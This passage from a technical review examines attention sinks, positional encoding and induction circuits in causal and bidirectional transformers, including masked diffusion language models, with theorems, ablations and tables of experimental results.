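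| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 4 | 2 (trigger) | 7 |
| Required output | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the actual task, tokens are vectors. Three coordinates mark whether a token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token, and at least two more hold content drawn from a continuous distribution. The BOS token has no content. The models consist of single-head causal attention layers, with no feed-forward layers or residual connections.

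For a single layer, the theorem states that for any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$ there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that every softmax model with worst-case error at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

at all non-trigger positions $i$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the inputs. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself, so the output at position 1 is BOS's own value vector (after the output matrix). The required output is zero, so this vector must be nearly zero.
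2. Suppose a non-trigger position often gives substantial weight to an ordinary token. The output there must also be zero. By comparing the text with prefixes of two or three tokens, where little is left to cancel anything, Ran-Milo shows that the ordinary token's value vector must be nearly zero too.
3. If this happens with more than negligible probability, there are two ordinary tokens with clearly different content that both have near-zero value vectors.
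4. Put each of them in front of the same trigger. The required averages differ, but the model has erased the difference, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but not every head needs one. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head that put almost no attention on BOS while others had strong sinks. ReLU attention, which doesn't normalize its weights, solves the task exactly with no attention on BOS.

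The proof uses the causal mask in step 1 and in the multi-layer case, where it relies on BOS never receiving anything from later tokens. Ran-Milo notes that the normalization can be relaxed while keeping the mask, by replacing softmax with any attention whose total weight stays above some positive constant and whose existing weights don't rise when another token is added.

The sink in this theorem is the first token by construction, because the task puts its only content-free token there. The reasoning in step 1 also shows why a causal model would need it there. If the content-free token were fifth, position 1 would hold an ordinary token that could attend only to itself. Position 1 could then output zero only if the value matrix erased that token's content, which would prevent the trigger from computing its average. A one-layer causal model would therefore fail whatever its weights, because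 positions before the content-free token can't attend to it. Bidirectional attention would remove this obstacle by making the token available to every position, though Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't cover that case.

How well the theorem applies to language models depends on how closely their heads resemble the task. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object that the proof makes the strong assumption that any pair of tokens that occurs in a text can also occur at positions 2 and 3. They drop this assumption and show, under milder conditions that they checked in pretrained models, that a head outputs zero for a token if and only if that token attends to BOS. Their setting also uses causal attention.

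One of their results applies equally to all positions. A head can make a group of tokens attend to a given sink exactly when two sets of vectors each fit into a half-space: the vectors of the attending tokens, and the differences between the sink's vector and every other token's. This holds, for example, if the sink's vector has zero or negative cosine similarity with all the others. BOS meets this condition in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, though geometrically any other token could too.

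### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Attention replaces separate vectors with averages, so repeated attention tends to make token vectors more alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this to stirring paint until a single colour remains. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this mixing, and that models need them more when they are deeper or process longer texts.

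Their theorem bounds how much a small change to one token's input can alter another token's final vector. The bound sums over all the paths through the layers by which information could travel from the first token to the second. Each path contributes the product of its attention weights, adjusted for residual connections. For example, a path with two attention steps of weight 0.5 contributes 0.25. If both receiving tokens instead put 0.95 of their attention on a sink, each step has a weight of at most 0.05 and the path contributes at most 0.0025.

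Barbero and colleagues assume a causal mask, so all paths run from left to right. The same analysis would work for bidirectional attention, which only adds paths, so the case for limiting mixing between tokens should be at least as strong there. The causal mask also prevents other tokens from passing information through the sink, because the first token receives nothing from the rest of the text. A bidirectional sink could pass information between tokens. If it attends to some token with weight 0.5 and every other token attends to the sink with weight 0.95, the path through the sink contributes 0.475. To prevent this, the sink would have to attend mostly to itself or keep its value vector close to zero.

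The evidence that attention sinks limit mixing between tokens is suggestive. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, and the change spread further through the other tokens' representations when they left out BOS. But leaving out BOS also gives the model an unusual input. In small models they trained, longer training contexts led to more sinks. The share of heads with a sink was 45.97% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73.49% in the 70B model and 78.29% in the 405B model. This fits the prediction that deeper models form more sinks, although the three models also differ in width and number of heads.

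Súkeník and colleagues show that dense attention can mix tokens less than sparse attention does. For example, a head might subtract half of whatever distinguishes the token it attends to. If every token attends only to itself, the differences between tokens shrink by half. If attention is even over a long text, the distinguishing parts nearly cancel in the average, so the tokens stay about as different as before. Such heads were rare in the pretrained models they measured, and in most heads token vectors became more similar as attention became more even.

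They also point out that a sink isn't the only way to prevent over-mixing. With diagonal attention, where each token attends only to itself, no information moves between tokens, and the head works like a feed-forward layer. This pattern is also common in trained models. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of cases, sinks need smaller weights than diagonal patterns, which would explain why sinks are more common.

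### Why the first token

Under a causal mask, every position can attend to the first token, and the rest of the text can't affect it, so a model can easily learn to give it a constant key and a small value vector.

The model still has to distinguish the first token from the others. The previous section showed that a model with RoPE can't do this if all the tokens are identical. When Gu and colleagues fed models a single repeated token, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from over 92% to zero in Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In GPT2-XL, which adds a learned position vector to each token, the share fell only from 77% to 62%.

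*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* offers a different explanation, based on how influence accumulates over layers. It treats the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to every token that may attend to it. Consider three tokens with even causal attention and no residual connections. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. In the second layer it averages vectors that are already mixtures, so token 1 reaches it in three ways:

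- through token 1, with weight $\tfrac13 \times 1$
- through token 2, with weight $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12$
- through token 3, with weight $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13$

The total is 11/18, or 0.61. Token 2 reaches it in only two ways, which add up to 0.28, and token 3 reaches it in one way, which contributes 0.11. The table continues the calculation. In the last two columns, each layer keeps half of the token's old vector and takes the other half from attention, as a simple stand-in for residual connections.

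| Layers | Causal, no residual | Causal, half residual | Bidirectional, half residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

(Each cell gives the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the third token's vector.)

The general theorem is that in a causal model without residual connections, the first token's share tends to 1 for every token in the text as layers are added. The attention weights may depend on content, provided that the query and key matrices and the products of the value matrices stay bounded. Softmax matters because it gives every visible token a positive weight, so no arrow in the graph disappears.

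This proof depends entirely on the mask, which determines which tokens can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Under a causal mask, only the first token can. A prefix mask, in which the first $K$ tokens are visible to every token, has $K$ such tokens. By the theorem for that case, influence converges to the prefix as a group, and each of its tokens keeps a share above some positive minimum.

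Real models don't collapse onto the first token in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections. If $\lambda_t$ is the share that layer $t$ takes from attention, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is infinite. A constant share, as in the table, only delays the collapse. At realistic depths, the mask's pull towards early tokens competes with the residual connections' pull towards recent ones, which *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) also derives. Influence is then often U-shaped across positions, as in the table's second row. Across 30 model-dataset combinations, estimating the residual share layer by layer cut the average gap between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09.

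More basically, accumulated influence isn't the same as a sink. In the three-token example, every head attends evenly, so no attention map contains a sink, but the first token still comes to dominate. Conversely, a sink with a near-zero value vector can receive almost all the attention and contribute almost nothing. The graph theorem explains a bias towards early content better than it explains heads that attend to the first token so that they contribute almost nothing.

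*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* tests for sinks in small attention-only networks with one head per layer. The networks learned to retrieve a label from eight item–label pairs, with the answer equally likely to be anywhere. The measure of sinks was how often a token received an attention weight above 0.2 over 10,000 sequences. Sinks appeared on the first token under a causal mask and on all $K$ prefix tokens under prefix masks with $K$ = 2, 4 and 6. When each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, sinks tended to form on the first token of the sequence if the window was large. The 0.2 threshold is lenient, because even when attention is spread evenly under a causal mask, each of the first four positions gives more than 0.2 to every token it can attend to. This favours the opening tokens before any sink has formed.

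Gu and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in larger models trained on ordinary text with a five-token prefix. Only one token became a sink, and it could be any of the prefix tokens. That fits the softmax argument better, because a head needs only one harmless place to put its attention. The mask seems to determine which tokens are candidates, and one of them then becomes the sink during training.

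### What to expect under bidirectional attention

The pressure to form a sink remains without the causal mask, because attention weights still sum to 1, heads still need a way to do nothing, and mixing is still a problem. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes the normalization argument for vision transformers, which use bidirectional attention, and so defines a sink as any position that attracts disproportionate attention.

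Without the causal mask, the structural reasons for a sink to form at the first token disappear. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes the usual first-token sink to early tokens being visible to all later ones, an advantage they lose when the mask is removed. In the graph argument, removing the mask is the same as using a prefix mask with $K$ equal to the length of the text, so every token keeps some influence and none has to dominate.

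A bidirectional model can still put its sink at the start, for example if every training text opens with the same BOS token, which is easy to recognize and safe to ignore with or without a causal mask. But a bidirectional sink also takes in information from the rest of the text, so its key and value can change whenever the text does. In a diffusion language model, the text changes at every denoising step, so a token that served as the sink in one step may not be the best choice in the next.

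## Training experiments that vary the mask or the positional encoding

Researchers train models from scratch, changing one part of the setup at a time, to see which of the possible solutions training produces. Experiments on position mostly remove the positional encoding. Experiments on attention sinks also change the data, the loss, the mask and the attention function.

### Removing the positional encoding

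In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained causal models of four sizes on the Pile, a large collection of English text. At each size, they compared a NoPE model with models that used learned position vectors, fixed sinusoidal vectors or ALiBi's distance penalty. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
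|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

The NoPE model did worst at every size, but only slightly worse than the model with learned encodings. The gap between NoPE and ALiBi shrank from 2.21 to 0.59 as the models grew. Each run lasted only 10,000 steps of 256,000 tokens (about 2.6 billion tokens in total), so the results are weak evidence about models trained on trillions.

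Haviv and colleagues also trained a bidirectional, BERT-style model, based on RoBERTa large, to fill in hidden words in sequences of 128 tokens. Its perplexity was 147.18 without positional encodings, 4.06 with learned ones, 4.07 with sinusoidal ones and 4.00 with ALiBi. Perplexities aren't comparable between causal and bidirectional models, because a model that fills in hidden words can use the text on both sides. The increase in loss is easier to compare: relative to learned encodings, having none added 0.004 to the average loss per predicted token in the 1.3-billion-parameter causal model and 3.6 in the bidirectional one. A perplexity of 147 is still far better than a blind guess among 50,000 tokens, as one would expect of a model that learns which words occur together but not their order.

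The two families differ in training objective as well as mask, as do Catruna and Radoi's matched induction models, so this experiment alone can't show that the missing mask caused the failure. The equivariance proof does show this, because it rules out any use of word order in a bidirectional NoPE model, whatever the objective.

Haviv and colleagues then looked for position inside the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which have 24 layers. For each layer they trained a probe to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023, and measured how far off it was on average:

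- At the first layer, the NoPE model's probe did no better than a random baseline.
- Within four layers it had become position-aware, and its error appeared to be lower than that of the ALiBi model's probe.
- By the middle layer it was about as accurate as the probe of the model with learned encodings.
- In the last layers the probes of all the models got markedly worse.

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer is enough to encode absolute position, so the trained model either uses more layers than it needs or encodes position some other way. The probe was also more accurate near the start of the text than near the end, as expected from the $1/m$ signals.

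Haviv and colleagues tested whether the model needs word order by shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measuring the loss on that token alone. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This rules out a bag-of-words model, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses *absolute* position. The loss would also rise for a network that tracked only which words came before which, and it may have risen partly because shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data.

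### What became of NoPE

The 2022 result was partly a rediscovery. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) traces it to work from 2019, in which causal language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers performed well without positional encodings. Speech recognition researchers adopted the idea immediately, and it became part of the standard recipe in the open-source toolkit ESPnet.

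Later comparisons have been less favorable to pure NoPE models. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports training a RoPE model and a NoPE model on 16 billion tokens of web text, with the NoPE model visibly worse throughout training. This is consistent with the results of Haviv and colleagues, who had no RoPE model and whose best relative encoding also clearly outperformed NoPE. The 2025 paper attributes the gap to optimization. A NoPE transformer can in principle express the same functions, but heads that attend along the diagonal of the attention matrix, or just off it, develop more slowly. Previous-token heads, which the textbook induction circuit depends on, attend just off the diagonal. On this account, an explicit encoding makes it easier for the model to learn to use the positional information that the causal mask already makes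 available.

NoPE is now a routine option, and *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) lists it with RoPE and ALiBi as one of three common choices for a small causal model. Researchers also build hybrids that use RoPE in some layers, or in some heads of each layer, and no encoding in the rest. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) finds that the NoPE attention in these hybrids is spread over more of the text than the RoPE attention and is better at roughly locating relevant information. Adding random noise to the RoPE attention hurts long-context performance more than adding the same noise to the NoPE attention. Both results are consistent with NoPE attention finding the right region of a long text and RoPE attention doing the more exact work.

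A NoPE layer in a hybrid relies on the causal mask for any position information of its own. With bidirectional attention, it would treat its input as an unordered set of vectors. The hybrid as a whole would still be sensitive to word order, because attention in the RoPE layers depends on position and can add word-order information to the residual stream for the NoPE layers to use. Removing the mask should therefore hurt a hybrid's performance, but much less than it hurt the BERT-style model's.

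Work on bidirectional diffusion models has moved towards richer positional encodings. *MDLMPE* (2026) proposes an encoding for masked diffusion that is recomputed from whatever part of the partly filled text attention can currently use. The paper's tests include retrofitting the encoding to LLaDA and Dream, and training matched 100-million-parameter models from scratch.

### Moving the sink under a causal mask

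Without a positional encoding, a transformer can still represent position and develop a first-token sink. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention. That threshold is strict enough for their 64-token test sequences, because a head that attended evenly under the causal mask would give the first token an average of only 0.074.

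| Encoding | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| T5-style relative | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

The T5-style model trained poorly, so its figure is weaker evidence. The NoPE model had no positional encoding, so it could have identified the first token only through the causal mask.

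The causal mask doesn't fix the attention sink at the first token. When Gu and colleagues put the same token at the second position of every training text, 69.03% of heads had a sink on it and none had one on the first token. Using the third position instead gave almost the same result, 69.64%. With a random token in the first position, the sink stayed there. With random tokens in both of the first two positions, it mostly moved to the second, where 14.08% of heads had a sink, compared with 1.98% for the first. Every later token could attend to the first one in all these runs, so being visible to all later tokens is not enough to make a token the sink.

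Gu and colleagues changed the mask itself by training with a five-token prefix, and the sink could then settle on any of the five tokens. In ordinary training the model never has to predict the first token, so they treat that token as a prefix of length one, which they lengthened to five. This also changed the loss, because the model no longer had to predict any of the five, so the run can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the loss.

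Training with a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to recent ones, shows that the sink forms at the first token of the text. Tokens close enough to the start still used that token as a sink, but later tokens typically did not use the earliest token in their window as one. With small enough windows, no sinks formed.

In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the fixed-token experiment to later positions by placing a constant token at position $k$ throughout pretraining. They write this token as [Mask], but it hides nothing and is unrelated to diffusion. When the constant token was at position 2, the sink formed on it instead of on the first token. When it was at about position 16 or later, the sink formed on the first token.

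The causal mask offers a plausible reason. Tokens at positions 2 to 15 can't attend to a constant token at position 16, so they need another sink, and the first token can serve as one for them and for every later token. The mask doesn't explain why positions 2 to 15 should matter when they are a small part of a training text.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter causal models on 100 billion tokens and varied which positions counted towards the loss.

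| Positions in the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Sinks mostly disappeared once the model no longer had to make predictions near the start of the text. Reduced training signal doesn't explain this, because the third and fifth rows include about as many positions as the first and have similar perplexities. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts, by letting a head ignore tokens that are further away. If the early positions contribute most to creating sinks, they probably also determine where the sink forms, and a token that most of them can't attend to would be less likely to become the sink.

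Fu and colleagues also describe Transformer-XL, a causal model with no first-token sink. This older design processes text in blocks and carries information from one block to the next. Its sinks are on punctuation and other special tokens, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the block-by-block training. Tokens in a block can usually attend to text from before the block, so the block's first token loses much of the advantage of being first.

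### Removing the sink while keeping the mask

Gu and colleagues also replaced the exponential in softmax with other functions of the score, with and without dividing by the total. When the weights did not sum to 1, they rescaled them solely for the purpose of measuring sinks.

| Function of the score | Divided by the total | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
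| Sigmoid | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | no | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| The score itself | no | 0.00% | 3.99 |

ELU plus one is another function that turns every score into a positive number. The two sigmoid rows are the most informative pair because they differ only in normalization. Removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from nearly a third to almost none and slightly lowered the loss. The result held at 1 billion parameters, where 45.11% of heads had a sink under softmax and 2.46% under sigmoid without normalization. At that size, the sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher, 3.10 against 3.07, and the model remained stable in later fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues did not test this beyond 1 billion parameters.

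Fu and colleagues' Elastic-Softmax is a milder change that keeps softmax but subtracts a learned amount from each head's attention weights and sets any negative results to zero. A head with nothing to attend to can therefore give no attention to any token. In small causal models, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 5.46% to 0.18%, while the loss barely changed (2.62 to 2.64).

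Gated attention leaves the attention weights alone. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let each head compute its output $r_i$ as usual and then multiply it by a gate:

$$r_i' = r_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the attending token's (normalized) vector, $W_\theta$ is a trained matrix, the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The causal mask stays and the weights still sum to 1. But a head that has nothing to contribute can now close its gate, so it no longer needs a harmless token to attend to.

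Qiu and colleagues tested the gate in models with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. With the gate, the first token's share of attention, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. They also compared variants of the gate to identify which of its properties matter.

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
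|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate value for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One value for each head | 7.3% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors, set by the token that receives attention | 29.7% |
| Learned constant, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The gates that nearly removed the sink could switch off each head almost completely, depending on the attending token. A sink can have the same effect, since the query determines how much of each token's attention goes to a harmless position. The gate in the last row is an especially useful control because it adds much the same components but can't switch a head off. With that gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as before.

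Sun and colleagues confirmed the effect at 7 billion parameters, where a gate on each entry reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%. These figures are shares of heads, whereas Qiu and colleagues' nearly identical figures are averages of attention. A gate that depended only on the token's position left the share at 41.1%, so the gate has to respond to content. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) develops a similar idea, comparing sinks to the routing in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some parts of the network handle a given token.

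Sinks can also become rare in an ordinary softmax model without a gate or a change to the loss. Sun and colleagues found them in only 4.1% of heads when each head's key vectors had 8 dimensions instead of 128, probably because 8 dimensions leave little room to separate the sink's key from the others. But this model was worse, with a perplexity of 11.3 instead of 10.1. Gu and colleagues trained their small model at a quarter of the usual learning rate for four times as many steps. It had sinks in 6.29% of heads instead of the default's 18.18%, and its loss was lower, at 3.67 instead of 3.73.

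### Mask and normalization side by side

| | Attention weights sum to 1 | Attention weights need not sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal mask** | Sinks are common, usually on the first token. They become rare with an output gate, or when the loss leaves out early positions. | Almost no sinks with sigmoid attention, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. |
| **Bidirectional attention** | BERT and vision transformers also concentrate attention on a few tokens, and gating reduces this. | |

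The evidence in the lower left cell comes from Bondarenko and colleagues (2023), whose work Qiu and colleagues cite as the closest predecessor of their own. Bondarenko and colleagues used gates to remove extreme attention weights from BERT and vision transformers, to make those models easier to compress. The lower right cell is empty because none of these experiments trained a bidirectional model with unnormalized attention. If the softmax argument is right, such a model would have no sinks.

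The top row shows that the causal mask is not sufficient for a sink, since sigmoid models keep the mask but have almost no sinks. The gated models show that the mask and softmax together are not sufficient either.

The evidence on whether the causal mask is necessary is less clear. Strongly concentrated attention also occurs in BERT, which has no causal mask, but BERT differs from a Llama-style model in much more than its mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu et al.) varies the mask alone, but only in small attention-only networks on an artificial task. The cleanest test would compare two full-size language models, one causal and one bidirectional, with the same data, objective and normalization. Both models could be trained with masked diffusion, which works with either kind of attention, but not with next-token prediction, which needs the causal mask.

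## Induction in matched autoregressive and diffusion models

An autoregressive model can copy only from earlier text, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. If a passage occurs twice, the second copy is easy to predict, but the first is as hard as if the passage occurred only once. For example, if a sequence consists of 100 random letters from a 20-letter alphabet followed by the same 100 letters, a causal model has at best a perplexity of 20 on the first copy and 1 on the second, for a geometric mean of about 4.5. A bidirectional model that fills in one hidden letter at a time can use either copy to complete the other, so it could reach a perplexity of 1 throughout.

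Protein language models, whose tokens are amino acids, show this difference. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, appended a second copy to each of 1,000 protein sequences. ESM-2, a bidirectional model trained to fill in hidden tokens, then predicted every token with near certainty (perplexity of about 1). The autoregressive model ProGen2 also improved, but much less. Kantroo and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to ProGen2 being able to use only the preceding copy. Random sequences gave the same pattern.

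Bidirectional copying requires the source to be visible. When Kantroo and colleagues hid the same position in both copies, ESM-2 became uncertain again, but hiding a different position in the second copy made no difference. A diffusion language model that starts from a row of mask tokens must therefore generate a passage once before it can copy it.

### Training the two kinds of model side by side

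Catruna and Radoi trained small autoregressive and diffusion transformers on the same web text. The models have one, two or three attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and the researchers trained each kind three times at each depth. Each run lasted 250,000 steps, with 128 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or about 16 billion tokens. The autoregressive models use a causal mask and predict the next token, while the diffusion models use bidirectional attention and predict hidden tokens. The architecture and training recipe are otherwise the same.

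Each test sequence is 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, so ordinary word statistics don't help predict them. In forward induction, the blank (a position that holds a mask token) is in the second copy and its source is in the first. Reverse induction swaps these positions. The autoregressive model receives the sequence without blanks and predicts the same tokens from the context to their left.

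The induction score measures how much the repetition helps:

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{repeated text}) - \log p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{unrepeated text}),$$

averaged over 3,328 tokens in each direction. The unrepeated text has blanks in the same places. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms, so a score of 4 means that repetition typically makes the correct token about 55 times as probable.

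One-layer models scored close to zero. Two- and three-layer models acquired induction abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps, with the diffusion models acquiring it somewhat earlier. At the end of training, the two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the source came before the blank (forward) and 4.07 when it came after (reverse). This gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the order made practically no difference. Autoregressive models have no reverse score because the causal mask prevents them from copying from later text.

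The diffusion models' higher forward score does not mean they are better at copying. Catruna and Radoi varied which of the four nearest tokens on each side of the blank were visible, while leaving the source copy intact and keeping the total number of mask tokens constant.

| Two-layer model | Context next to the predicted token | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | left | 3.46 |
| Diffusion | left | 2.23 |
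| Diffusion | left and right | 4.39 |

The diffusion model did clearly worse than the autoregressive one when it had only left context. With context on both sides, its score was close to the sum of its left-only and right-only scores, so its advantage comes from having both.

The one-sided comparison somewhat disadvantages the diffusion model. During training, it rarely had to predict a token with the four tokens to its left visible and the four to its right hidden. If each token is hidden independently, that pattern occurs at no more than about one position in 256, even at the masking rate that makes it most likely. The autoregressive model was trained throughout to predict from left context alone. This difference in training could explain part of the gap between 2.23 and 3.46.

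One neighbour is nearly always enough to identify the source, because in a copy of 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the token to the left of the blank has only about a 0.5% chance of occurring a second time. Additional neighbours still help because they help the heads concentrate their attention on the source, as the circuit shows.

### How the diffusion circuit fills a blank

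Suppose that the text around the blank is W X [MASK] Y R and that the other copy contains W X A Y R. The diffusion models fill in A in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes a record of X into the residual stream at the blank and at A, since X stands to the left of both. A next-token head does the same with Y, which stands to their right.
2. In the second layer, induction heads build a query at the blank from one of these records and a key at A from the same record. The query and key match, so the heads attend from the blank to A.
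3. The induction heads copy A's identity to the blank, which raises the probability of A there.

The steps are the same whether A is before or after the blank. The next-token head does not copy from later text but supplies the right-hand neighbour, which helps find a source in either direction.

To study the weights, Catruna and Radoi replaced the models' layer normalization with fixed scaling and briefly retrained the models. This let them split an attention score into contributions from earlier components. They then ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with its average output over unrepeated text. The table gives the range over three runs at each depth.

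| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward score | 3.54 to 3.88 | 4.51 to 4.73 |
| Reverse score | 3.70 to 3.84 | 4.48 to 4.85 |
| Drop without the previous-token head | 2.07 to 2.47 | 3.00 to 3.30 |
| Drop without the next-token head | 1.62 to 2.11 | 2.16 to 3.30 |
| Induction heads' attention from the blank to the source | 0.25 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.70 |

Every model had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head and four or five induction heads in the second layer. No other head in that layer put more than about 0.03 of its attention on the source. In some models, the drops in score from the two ablations add up to more than the whole score, because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

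Catruna and Radoi used conflict prompts to show that either neighbour of a masked token can determine the answer. Each prompt contained X [MASK] Y and two competing sources for the blank: X A Q, which matches only the left neighbour, and J B Y, which matches only the right. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability, with log probabilities that differed by −0.01 to 0.32. When both sources supported A, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A.

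The circuit also uses tokens two places away. Catruna and Radoi built sequences in which only a short stretch around the blank matched the source:

| Matching neighbours on each side | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 4.29 |

Longer matches added almost nothing, so the effective window is five tokens, including the blank. The near-zero score without matching neighbours is also evidence against a shortcut in which a head simply attends to the position 256 places away. Weaker first-layer heads supply the tokens two places away, and ablating one of them raises the loss by 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

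The second pair of neighbours nearly doubles the score because softmax is very sensitive to differences between attention scores. If one match raises the source's attention score to 4 above those of the other 511 positions, the source gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 511)$, or 0.10. If another match adds 2 more, the weight rises to 0.44. The second match therefore makes the heads attend much more to a source that one neighbour had already identified.

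The weights support this account of the matching step. In every induction head examined, the largest contribution to the score between the blank and the source came from the same first-layer head at both positions. That contribution ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, and no other exceeded 2.4. The evidence for copying is less complete. In one representative induction head, attending to a token tends to raise that token's probability, but the token ranks first in the head's output for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary. Several heads together could still copy more reliably.

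### Separating the mask from the objective

In the textbook circuit, the induction head's query comes from the visible token A, and only the key at the source needs information from a previous-token head. In the diffusion model, the query at the blank also needs information from neighbouring tokens.

This difference comes from the training objective, so it would remain even if the diffusion model had a causal mask. A previous-token head could still write X into the blank and into an earlier A, and an induction head could still match the two. The mask would remove the next-token head and any copying from later text.

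The important factor is whether the token at the predicting position is visible. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) describes autoregressive models as combining causal attention with shift-by-one prediction, in which each position predicts the token after it. Dream-7B keeps that shift despite its diffusion objective, so when the token before a blank is visible, its embedding could supply Dream's query directly, as in an autoregressive model.

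Catruna and Radoi changed the mask and the objective together. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that this problem affects most comparisons of autoregressive and diffusion models. Training all four combinations of mask and objective with the same data, model size and number of steps would separate the two effects. The table lists the predictions from the circuit arguments for each combination.

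| | Next-token objective | Hidden-token objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal mask** | Query from the visible token. Copies from earlier text. | Query from the blank's left neighbours. Copies from earlier text. |
| **Bidirectional attention** | Query from the visible token. Copies from the prefix, perhaps by a different circuit. | Query from neighbours on both sides. Copies from earlier and later text. |

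Catruna and Radoi trained the top-left and bottom-right combinations. The simplest way to fill the top-right cell would be to add a causal mask to their diffusion model and change nothing else. If the model's left-context score stayed near 2.23, the objective would likely explain why the diffusion model falls short of 3.46. If the score rose to 3.46, the more likely explanation would be that the bidirectional model had less training in using context from one side alone.

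Such a model would be harder to train. *Causal Autoregressive Diffusion Language Model* (2026) combines diffusion training with a strictly causal mask and reports a problem it calls information collapse, in which a causal model has little context to predict from when the tokens just before the predicted one are hidden. A bidirectional model can still use the text that follows. The test should therefore score only blanks whose left neighbours are visible. It should also have the model predict each token at the blank itself, rather than shifting predictions by one place as the paper's model does.

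Xue and colleagues also trained a causal model on an objective equivalent to masked diffusion. It predicts tokens in random order, and its input includes the position of the next token to predict. That position gives an induction head another way to find the right neighbours, so the model is a less direct control for the circuit Catruna and Radoi found.

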